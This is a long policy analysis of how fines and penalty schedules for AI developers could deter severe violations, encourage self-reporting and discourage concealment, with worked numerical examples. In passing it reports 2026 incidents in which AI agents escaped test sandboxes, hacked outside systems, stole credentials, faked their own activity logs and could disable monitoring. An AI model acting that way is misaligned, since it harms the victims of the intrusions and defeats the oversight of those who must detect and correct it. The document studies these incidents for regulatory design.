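Governments can misuse the power to exclude a company. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute wasn't about a safety violation. If developers think they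 can be excluded for political reasons, the threat of exclusion gives them less reason to avoid severe violations.

The episode also suggests that a large developer can survive losing one important customer. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might damage its reputation and drive away customers, yet its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

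### Safety rules enforced before any harm

If a regulator requires a safeguard and inspects for it, the expected fine only has to exceed what a developer gains by skipping the safeguard, not the cost of a disaster. Under strict liability, the developer with €20 billion in assets saves €300 million by skipping the safeguard but adds €200 million to its expected damages, so it gains €100 million. If inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing, a fine of €170 million is enough to deter it. The EU's 3% cap would allow a fine of that size for any developer with a turnover above €5.7 billion.

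This remedy depends less on the company's wealth than the others do, but it requires the regulator to know which safeguards work. A developer usually knows more about its own models than a regulator does, and a rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. Liability avoids that difficulty by leaving the choice of precautions to the developer. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability addresses the central problem directly because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. The paper responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until lawmakers regulate AI properly.

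His argument is strongest for harms that a developer can pay for. For larger harms, liability works only with punitive damages or insurance, and both require a court or an insurer to estimate the same risks that a regulator would. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors in designing AI laws. A law can combine the two by requiring safeguards for catastrophic risks and using liability for the rest.

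### Do investors, customers and lawsuits punish severe violations more?

Even if fines are flat, a company's other losses may rise with the severity of the violation. A 1% fall in the value of a $2 trillion company costs its shareholders $20 billion, about eight times the maximum fine if fines are capped at 3% of turnover and turnover is $81 billion. If share prices fall further after worse violations, investors could provide much of the marginal deterrence that the law doesn't.

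Research on other industries suggests that the size of a company's reputational loss depends on who the victims are. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misreporting their finances, and estimated that reputational damage cost these companies more than 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so there was little or no separate reputational loss.

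In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo found that British financial firms' reputational losses were, on average, nearly nine times their fines. These losses were associated with misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not with misconduct that harmed outsiders. Customers have more reason to leave a company that might cheat them than one that harms strangers.

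Many of the gravest AI risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, would fall on outsiders. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face hack fits the research. The company's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the quarter that included the hack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. New models and lower prices helped, and revenue might have grown faster without the hack. Customers might react very differently to an incident that killed people.

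Lawsuits have already cost one developer much more than any AI safety fine could have. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). That is 1,500 times California's maximum fine and about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. The settlement also scaled with the violation, at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

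The copyright owners' damages were unusually easy to calculate, because a list of the copied books identified the victims and the law sets damages per work. People harmed by a cyberattack would have to prove that a particular model made the attack possible and that the developer was at fault, and the developer could blame the attacker. Where victims can prove their case, damages can keep rising with the harm after a fine has reached its cap, up to what the company can pay.

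## Do penalties lead companies to hide violations instead of limiting them?

Penalties can lead companies to hide violations. A company that reports its own violation will almost certainly be fined, but if it stays silent, it pays only if someone finds out. When the law gives little credit for reporting and adds little to the penalty for lying, silence is often cheaper, and it saves the most money on the worst violations because their fines are largest. Nevertheless, in 2026 several AI developers disclosed serious incidents that California's AI safety law did not require them to report.

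### After the violation has begun

Suppose a developer discovers that three weeks ago it released a model without a required safeguard. It can withdraw the model, repair it, tell the regulator, carry on, or hide the evidence. It can also combine these, for example by repairing the fault and hiding that it existed. The company can no longer avoid the original violation, so its decision now depends on how much more it expects to pay for continuing the violation than for ending it.

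Repairing a model limits the harm but may also reveal the violation. Suppose the fine is €100 million, and the chance of discovery is 20% if the developer does nothing and 70% if it repairs the model, because customers will ask why the model changed. The repair then adds €50 million to the expected fine, on top of the engineering cost. The fine therefore discourages the repair unless the regulator lowers it for developers that repair their models or raises it for those that knowingly continue the violation.

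Hiding a violation also stops victims from protecting themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model stole a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. A company can't replace stolen credentials until it learns of the theft.

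### How large a discount makes reporting worthwhile?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement. A company that cares only about money reports a violation if the reduced fine is no higher than the expected fine for silence. With a fine of €100 million and a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs €20 million on average. If the regulator sets the fine for companies that report at €20 million, they have no reason to stay silent. The violation still costs them €20 million, so the discount doesn't encourage anyone to commit it.

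Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of detecting the companies that come forward, and those companies face a definite penalty instead of the risk of one. In 1999 the economist Robert Innes added a third benefit, which is that a company that reports can clean up at once, while one that hides a violation may not clean up until the authority catches it.

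In this example, a 50% discount for reporting would fail because the company would still pay €50 million, more than the expected fine of €20 million if it stays silent. Suppose a severe violation carries a fine of €500 million, also with a 20% chance of discovery, so the expected fine for staying silent is €100 million. An 80% discount on both fines would match these expected fines and preserve the €80 million difference between them. But if the regulator charged the same €20 million for any reported violation, or granted full amnesty, marginal deterrence would disappear for a company that plans to report, because it would pay the same whichever violation it committed.

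After a violation, companies often learn more about how likely they are to be caught. Feess and Walzl analyse this situation in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*. A developer whose model has hacked another company, for example, may find that the victim has already noticed, or that nobody has. Suppose half of violators learn that their chance of discovery is 80% and the other half that it is 10%. With a €100 million fine and no discount for reporting, a company planning a violation expects to pay €45 million. If reporting cuts the fine to €50 million, only companies in the first group report, so the violations least likely to be discovered still go unreported. The discount also weakens deterrence, because the expected cost of a violation falls to €30 million.

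In Feess and Walzl's model, the best discount shrinks as offenders' chances of being caught vary more, at least when those chances are evenly spread. They could vary widely in AI, since one victim may be a security company and another a small business that monitors nothing.

### Spending to avoid detection

A steep penalty schedule gives companies more reason to hide severe violations than minor ones. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $40 million from a minor violation with a $60 million fine, or $100 million from a severe one with a $250 million fine. Either violation had a 50% chance of being detected. The developer chose the minor one, for an expected net gain of $10 million.

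Now suppose the developer can spend $30 million on concealment that lowers the chance of detection to 20%. Hiding the minor violation would save only $18 million in expected fines, so it isn't worth the money. Hiding the severe one would save $75 million. The severe violation now nets $20 million after the expected fine and the cost of concealment, so the developer commits it and hides it.

A fine above $300 million for the severe violation would reverse the choice again, but it would also give the company reason to spend even more on concealment. Innes found in 2001 that self-reporting also helps with this problem, because a company that intends to report a violation has no reason to spend money hiding it.

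An AI developer may be able to conceal violations with almost no effort, by not looking for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. It disclosed in September that this search had missed a fourth incident, from January, and that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so a developer that avoids discovering incidents also avoids the deadline.

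AI models can also tamper with evidence themselves. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the research group METR found OpenAI's agents (models that act with little supervision) had faked parts of their own activity logs before the attack on Hugging Face. Good record-keeping may therefore not be enough for a regulator or the developer.

### When does lying to a regulator pay?

Suppose a regulator asks a company about a violation it has committed. If the company admits the violation, it pays a fine F. If it lies, it pays F plus an additional fine L only if the lie is discovered. If the chance of discovery is q, the company pays q(F + L) on average by lying, so lying is cheaper when q is less than F/(F + L). The table applies this formula to the maximum fines in the texts published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission and the California Legislature, and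 to the caps in New York and Illinois.

| Violation | Fine for it | Added fine for lying | Lying is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned practice | 7% | 1% | 87.5% |
| EU, most other duties | 3% | 1% | 75% |
| EU, general-purpose model, if fines add up | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| EU, general-purpose model, if 3% caps the total | 3% | none | 100% |
| California | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
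| New York and Illinois, if the lie counts as a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | 25% |

The EU's rules for AI systems give companies the strongest reason to lie about the worst category of violation, because the fine for lying stays at 1% of turnover while the fine for the violation rises from 3% in the middle tier to 7% for banned practices. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion has a 50% chance of being exposed, lying saves it an average of €600 million for a banned practice and €200 million for a middle-tier violation.

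The right fine for lying depends on the violation the company is hiding and on how likely the lie is to come out, so no fixed percentage is large enough in every case. At a 50% chance of exposure, the added fine has to equal the fine for the violation, and at 30% it has to be about 2.3 times as large.

Regulators can make lying more expensive than the table suggests if the violation itself deserves less than the maximum fine. Suppose a company would pay €100 million if it were honest and €300 million in total if it were caught lying. At a 50% chance of exposure, lying costs €150 million on average, so honesty is cheaper. The authority can't increase the fine this way if the violation already deserves the full 3%. The EU's 1% tier applies only to answers to an authority's request, so it doesn't penalize a company for staying silent before an authority asks.

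Individuals may face harsher penalties for a cover-up than for the original failure, and the threat of a criminal record can deter a manager from lying, however much the lie would save the company. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept quiet for about a year, although US regulators were already investigating an earlier breach. The company later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the federal investigation.

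### Whistleblowers, audits and credit for reporting

California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, as the advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, namely employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

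Whistleblowers can make silence risky if enough people know about a violation. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five people and 64% with 20, which is above the 50% threshold for California in the table. Severe incidents usually take more people to investigate and repair, so whistleblowing may raise the expected penalty for them even where the fine is flat. A company can respond by telling fewer people, but that leaves fewer to work on the repair.

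The findings of an outside audit depend partly on who sets its limits. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. Both companies admitted investigators voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

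Outside testers can also make concealment impossible when the developer has no say in whether their findings stay secret. On 4 August, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Reducing fines for companies that report their own violations would encourage reporting, but AI laws leave the size of any reduction unclear. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its violation, but doesn't set a discount. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, doesn't mention self-reporting, and neither does California's penalty section. At a 50% chance of exposure, a company would need a discount of at least a third on the maximum fine in the EU's middle tier to prefer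 reporting a violation to hiding it, and about 43% on the maximum fine for a banned practice. A cautious lawyer who can't predict the discount may advise the company to assume there won't be one.

### What other industries learned from voluntary disclosure

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the discounts it gives on fines when companies report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through regular audits or a similar system, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules, so the company doesn't profit from the violation. Unlike California's reporting deadline, the higher discount for systematic discovery gives companies a reason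 to look for violations.

The discount seems to attract mostly minor cases. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Companies may have more minor violations to report, but the policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger. That exclusion preserves the difference between the penalties for minor and serious violations that a company faces before it acts, but it removes the reward for reporting the worst violations afterwards.

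In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities in the same programme were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The first result fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which reducing penalties for self-reporting works only if companies that stay silent risk being caught. A regulator that cuts inspections because it expects companies to report themselves may therefore receive fewer reports.

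American aviation separates reporting from punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to a system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules and removes the reporters' names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, didn't commit it deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The number of reports shows that people will disclose mistakes under these terms, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

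A company can also report a violation and continue it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before completing the inspections, and six turned out to have cracks. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. The FAA's disclosure programme required airlines to stop a violation immediately, but a local FAA inspector had accepted Southwest's report without making sure that the airline had stopped flying the uninspected aircraft.

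### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. By 21 July, OpenAI could have concealed its role only if nobody traced the attack, which involved hundreds of agents.

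Anthropic had a better chance of keeping its incidents secret, because the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. It began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, identified three incidents the next day, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests.

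California would probably not have fined these companies for staying silent, because its reporting rule didn't cover the OpenAI hack or, according to Mission Local, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The companies must have had other reasons to disclose. One may be that after OpenAI's announcement, admitting a similar incident looked better than having a journalist reveal it later. If exposure after a cover-up would harm a company ten times as much as prompt disclosure, silence does less expected harm to the company only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

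Disclosure burdened the companies, though how much is hard to measure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began and had to search a vast number of records. European regulators sent it formal requests for documents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was also likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. But Anthropic had paid no fine over the incidents by early December, and its revenue kept growing quickly.

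OpenAI may end up paying more for its incidents, because California sued it on 16 November under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws rather than its AI safety law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" from investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

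The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half of California's maximum for a single violation of its AI safety law. If it instead counted each misled customer, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. That amount would grow with the company's gains and could far exceed the fines.

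Other developers could draw two opposite lessons from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state accuses OpenAI of revealing too little, which suggests that partial disclosure is risky and might lead a developer to publish everything. But according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint also draws on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. That might lead a developer to write less down. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

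The state may have sued OpenAI because its incident was worse, so the different treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show that candour helped. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic's models worked alone and used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

Anthropic's experience also shows why regulators should tolerate errors in early reports. In July, the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour. It withdrew that judgement in September because further tests suggested that the models had acted recklessly and ignored evidence that their targets were real. California lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the state penalised every error in a first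 report, developers would have a reason to wait until the deadline, and victims would learn of incidents later.

Even developers that disclosed incidents chose what to publish. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. If California's figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 other incidents only because it investigated. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them. No comparable figures exist for developers that the state hasn't investigated.

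## How could a penalty schedule for AI companies be built?

A workable schedule would base fines mainly on the safeguards a company left out, increase the fines for harm that investigators can count, and keep the highest fines for the most dangerous violations. Fines for minor violations are the hardest to set. If the cap on fines is low compared with what companies can gain, a fine for minor violations that is high enough to deter one company can leave another with a reason to commit a severe violation. Raising the cap or discovering severe violations more often removes this conflict.

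### What should the fine rise with?

A legislature can measure severity by the harm a violation caused, the risk it created or the safeguards the company omitted. Harm is often the easiest of these to prove, but fines based on it deter poorly when they are capped. Suppose a missing safeguard creates a 2% chance of a €5 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of €100 million. If the regulator fines the company only after a disaster, and can charge at most €300 million, the expected fine is €6 million. If the regulator instead charges €100 million whenever it finds the safeguard missing, and it finds 70% of such cases, the expected fine is €70 million.

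Risk would be the better measure if anyone could calculate it. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that "probability", "severity" and even "combination" are open to interpretation. Nobody could know that the chance in the example was 2% rather than 0.2%. Critics of graduated fines can fairly object that severity is also hard to judge before harm occurs.

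A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by ranking safeguards in advance, according to the worst outcome each is meant to prevent. A safeguard against helping someone build a biological weapon would rank far above a label on AI-generated images. An inspector would then only have to establish whether the safeguard was working, weak or absent. The ranking would contain mistakes, but a company could read it before making a decision, whereas an expert's probability estimate would come afterwards.

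*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already set reporting deadlines that depend on an incident's severity. Developers therefore have to grade an incident soon after discovering it, when they may know little about the damage.

Harm can still add to the fine, for example through a charge for each outside computer system that a model enters. This can punish bad luck, because two developers may omit the same safeguard and only one may suffer an incident. But if most of the fine depends on the omission, luck affects only the smaller part, which the developer can still limit after the incident begins.

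Regulators shouldn't fine a developer that had every required safeguard in place. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even good governance systems can only reduce risk, so regulators struggle to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. Basing fines on omitted safeguards makes large fines easier to defend, because the regulator is punishing a decision rather than an accident.

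### Deliberate violations and honest mistakes

A company can choose the less harmful of two violations only if it knows about both, so marginal deterrence depends on the fines for deliberate violations. The schedule should state those fines and discount them for honest mistakes. Stating the fines for mistakes and raising them for intent works less well under a cap, because the cap can shrink the difference between the fines for minor and severe violations. For example, the fine for a mistake might be €60 million for a minor violation and €300 million for a severe one, with a cap of €300 million. If the regulator doubles fines for intent, a deliberate minor violation costs €120 million but a deliberate severe one still costs €300 million, so the difference falls from €240 million to €180 million.

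A discount for honest mistakes could also reward developers that avoid looking for incidents. Raskolnikov notes that American tax law treats taxpayers as negligent if they don't make a reasonable attempt to comply. An AI law could similarly reserve the discount for developers that looked for faults but missed one.

### Two companies under one cap

The fine for a minor violation affects companies differently, depending on what else they could gain. In this example, fines are capped at €300 million, and the regulator catches 40% of minor violations and 70% of severe ones. Company A could gain €20 million from a minor violation or €150 million from a severe one. Company B could gain €40 million or €230 million. Each company can commit only one violation.

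If the fine for a severe violation is set at the cap, the expected fine is €210 million. Company A would lose €60 million by committing the severe violation, so it doesn't, but Company B would still gain €20 million.

To deter A from the minor violation as well, the expected fine for it must exceed €20 million, so at 40% detection the fine itself must exceed €50 million. But B will give up the severe violation only if its net gain from the minor one exceeds €20 million, so the fine must be below €50 million. A fine above €50 million therefore makes A comply but leaves B committing the severe violation, while a lower fine moves B to the minor violation but leads A to commit it too. The first two rows of the table show this conflict, and the other rows show what removes it. Fines are in millions of euros.

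| Minor fine | Severe fine | Severe violations caught | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 70% | complies | severe |
| 40 | 300 | 70% | minor | minor |
| 60 | 310 | 70% | complies | minor |
| 60 | 300 | 75% | complies | minor |
| 110 | 330 | 70% | complies | complies |
| 110 | 300 | 80% | complies | complies |

If the legislature cannot change the cap or the detection rate, it has to choose which company to deter. With one company of each kind, a fine below €50 million reduces total harm if a severe violation causes more than twice as much harm as a minor one.

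A slightly higher cap avoids this choice. With a cap of €310 million, any minor fine between €50 million and €67.5 million deters A and diverts B. With a cap of €330 million, the severe violation is no longer profitable for B, so the minor fine can rise above €100 million and both companies comply. Catching more of the severe violations has the same effect. Catching more of the minor ones doesn't help, because it lowers the fine that deters A and the fine that diverts B by the same amount.

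Linking the cap to revenue would raise it for B if B is the larger company. If A's cap is €300 million and B has 10% more revenue, B's cap is €330 million, which is enough to deter it. The cap would still not deter a small developer whose violation is unusually profitable. Anthropic (2026) recommends in its Advanced AI Framework that governments scale civil penalties with global annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations. These penalties would apply to failures to run required tests, publish a safety framework or report incidents.

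Anthropic, which would be subject to these penalties, doesn't propose amounts. It separately lists fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks among the remedies an agency might have, but doesn't say whether they should be larger than the fines for missing paperwork.

### Are low fines licences to violate?

A low fine for minor violations can work like a licence to commit them. It does in the second row of the table, where Company A pays €16 million on average for a violation worth €20 million. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. A legislature might tolerate A's minor violation to keep Company B from committing the severe one. It can also make the fine less like a licence by having the regulator order the company to stop and fine it further for each day it doesn't.

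When a penalty schedule gives companies time to correct a violation, those that correct it pay no fine. An earlier Anthropic proposal for transparency rules combines civil penalties for material violations with a 30-day right to correct them, and doesn't limit that right to minor violations. A developer could then skip a safeguard to meet a release date, install it after the attorney general complained, and keep the customers it had won in the meantime.

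Letting companies correct violations without penalty is safer when the correction also removes the gain. A company that publishes a missing document a month late still pays its staff to write it, so it has saved little, provided the document didn't hide anything. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalize a truthful disclosure alone. It would still penalize knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records.

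The starting date also matters. A company loses nothing by waiting for the regulator's notice if the 30 days begin when that notice is sent. If they begin when the company discovers the error, waiting uses up the time, though a company could still avoid looking for errors. ARI's blueprint reduces that problem by having government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the start.

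For severe violations, the time allowed to fix the problem has to depend on the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would generally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional emergency order, unless the risk was too imminent.

### Steps or a continuous scale?

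The gap between the fines has to be wide enough to deter the company that has the most to gain from choosing the severe violation over the minor one. The severe violation would gain Company B €190 million more than the minor one, and Company A €130 million more. With the minor fine at €60 million, a severe fine of about €220 million would be enough for A to prefer the minor violation, but deterring B from the severe one would take about €306 million. A regulator won't know these gains exactly, but it can estimate them from what a safeguard costs and what an earlier release is worth.

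A fine can rise from the lower amount to the higher one in a single step or on a continuous scale. For example, a rule might allow a model to help with no more than 2% of the cyberattack requests in a standard test. A stepped schedule might charge €60 million for a score above 2% and €300 million for a score above 10%. A continuous one might start at €60 million and add €30 million for each percentage point above 2%, up to €300 million at 10%.

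Under the stepped schedule, a developer whose model scores 3% can let the score rise almost to 10% without paying more. Critics usually object to sharp steps for this reason, since companies can stop just below them. If a developer would otherwise have released a model scoring 15%, stopping at 9.9% is the improvement the step is intended to produce. The harm occurs when developers that would have stayed near 3% let their scores rise, which the continuous scale gives them a reason not to do.

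However, the continuous scale requires more accurate measurement. An error of one percentage point changes the fine by €30 million anywhere on the scale. Under the stepped schedule, the same error usually changes nothing, but near the boundary it changes the fine by €240 million. Developers and regulators would therefore argue about every score under the continuous scale, whereas the stepped schedule would limit their arguments to the few scores near the boundary but make those arguments much harder fought.

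Under American tax law, the penalty for misstating a value grows with the size of the misstatement, and its rate also jumps at a boundary. Raskolnikov describes a rate of 20% for a "substantial" misstatement and 40% for a "gross" one. An AI law could use a few tiers, each with a range of fines, and place the boundaries where the danger changes most, for example where a model begins to give useful help to people without expert training.

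Companies may also manipulate the measurement. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear rules for counting a model's cost and computing power create loopholes in laws that use those figures as thresholds. Test scores have a similar weakness if a developer can train its model on the test. If the regulator keeps some test questions secret, it is harder for a developer to aim for a score of 9.9%, and a developer that can't predict its exact score has to leave a margin.

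### Larger fines or more inspections?

In the example, the regulator catches severe violations more often than minor ones. But a missing safeguard may well be harder to find than a late document, and reversing the two rates changes the result. If the regulator detects only 40% of severe violations, the maximum fine for one has an expected value of €120 million. Company A would then gain €30 million from the severe violation, and B would gain €110 million. Abolishing the minor fine wouldn't divert either company to the minor violation, which is worth €20 million to A and €40 million to B. Deterring B from the severe violation would take a fine above €575 million.

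A larger fine can make up for poor detection only until it reaches the cap, so regulators have to use inspections to deal with violations that are both severe and well hidden.

Curl and Rozenshtein go further, writing that the certainty of punishment matters far more for deterrence than its size. They conclude that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring than from raising statutory penalties. They add that well-publicised enforcement may do more by making other companies expect punishment than by its direct effect on the defendant. Their source is the criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime, which may not apply to companies. Even if it doesn't, detection has an advantage over a larger fine because it lets the regulator end the violation.

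*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from an example based on India's data protection law that detection, not the size of the fine, limits compliance. In the example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance, or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15% chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish, non-compliance costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies, as it would at any chance above 2.9%.

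That inference depends heavily on the assumed reputational loss. At 15%, the loss alone averages 150 million rupees, so the company would comply even if the fine were zero. The example also lets the company choose only between complying and not complying, so a regulator can't use it to work out how to keep a company that has decided to violate from doing something worse.

Higher fines can reduce inspections. Suppose an inspection costs a regulator €1 million and the regulator values catching a violation at €10 million. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 10%. If a larger fine leads more companies to comply, the regulator inspects less, and violations rise again until they reach 10%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments partly confirmed it. Higher punishment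 reduced inspections, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. A law can prevent the decline in inspections by setting a minimum number.

US policymakers are already considering permanent inspection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. If such measures raised detection to 80% for both kinds of violation, fines of €60 million and €300 million would completely deter A and B.

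### Violations that continue

A daily charge gives a company a reason to stop, but the rate should depend on the tier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching the reporting, audit and framework duties, and up to $10 million for disobeying an emergency order, with criminal liability if the breach was wilful.

The tenfold difference creates marginal deterrence only after the government has issued an order. Before that, a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework faces the same maximum daily penalty as one that publishes a report late. A law could avoid this by applying the higher rate to any missing safeguard against catastrophic risk, whether or not the government has noticed it.

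Daily charges also need to stay outside the cap on the original fine. If they counted towards a €300 million cap, a developer paying €5 million a day would reach it within 60 days, or immediately if it had already received the maximum fine. After that, continuing the violation would cost the developer nothing more. The total may still need some limit to be proportionate, but once the charges reached that limit, the regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model instead.

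### A hospital or an employer

A small deployer has less to gain from a violation, so even a modest cap may be high enough. Suppose an employer with a turnover of €40 million uses an AI tool to screen job applicants. It saves €5,000 by not telling applicants about the tool, and €60,000 by letting the tool reject people without any human check. If the regulator catches 10% of the first kind of violation and 30% of the second, a fine above €50,000 deters the first and a fine above €200,000 deters the second. A cap of 3% of turnover would allow fines of up to €1.2 million.

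Detection is the greater problem, because a regulator can visit five developers every month but not every employer. If it caught only 3% of the unchecked rejections, the fine would have to exceed €2 million, which is above the cap. Complaints from applicants could raise the detection rate at little cost, but only if applicants know that a machine rejected them. The fine for failing to tell them therefore shouldn't be too low, as with a developer's safety reports.

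A hiring tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so regulators could instead measure severity by the number of applicants it rejected, which investigators can count. The employer could pay a base fine of €250,000 plus €200 for each applicant who doesn't receive a fresh decision within 60 days. If a proper review costs €30 per applicant, the employer saves money by reviewing everyone. Allowing time for correction is more useful here than for a frontier developer, because the employer can undo much of the harm.

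Deployers often can't see why a tool fails. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend the tort law principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. The developer should pay most of the fine if it concealed that its tool was biased, but the employer should pay most of it if it skipped a human check that the developer's instructions required.

Penalties for a hospital are harder to design, because a wrong treatment decision may be irreversible and a fine may take money from patients. Fining a public hospital may also only move money from one public budget to another. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) examines the duty of many public bodies to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's rights. The Act sets no specific fine for skipping the assessment, and the study warns that exempting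 public bodies from fines would undermine the duty.

If a country exempts hospitals, its schedule will have to rely on other sanctions, such as orders to stop using a tool or penalties for the managers responsible. These should also rise with the severity of the violation. A hospital that files its assessment late might have to publish an apology, while one that keeps using a tool after doctors report dangerous errors might lose permission to use it. Before withdrawing permission, the regulator should check what would replace the tool.

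### How much discretion should regulators have?

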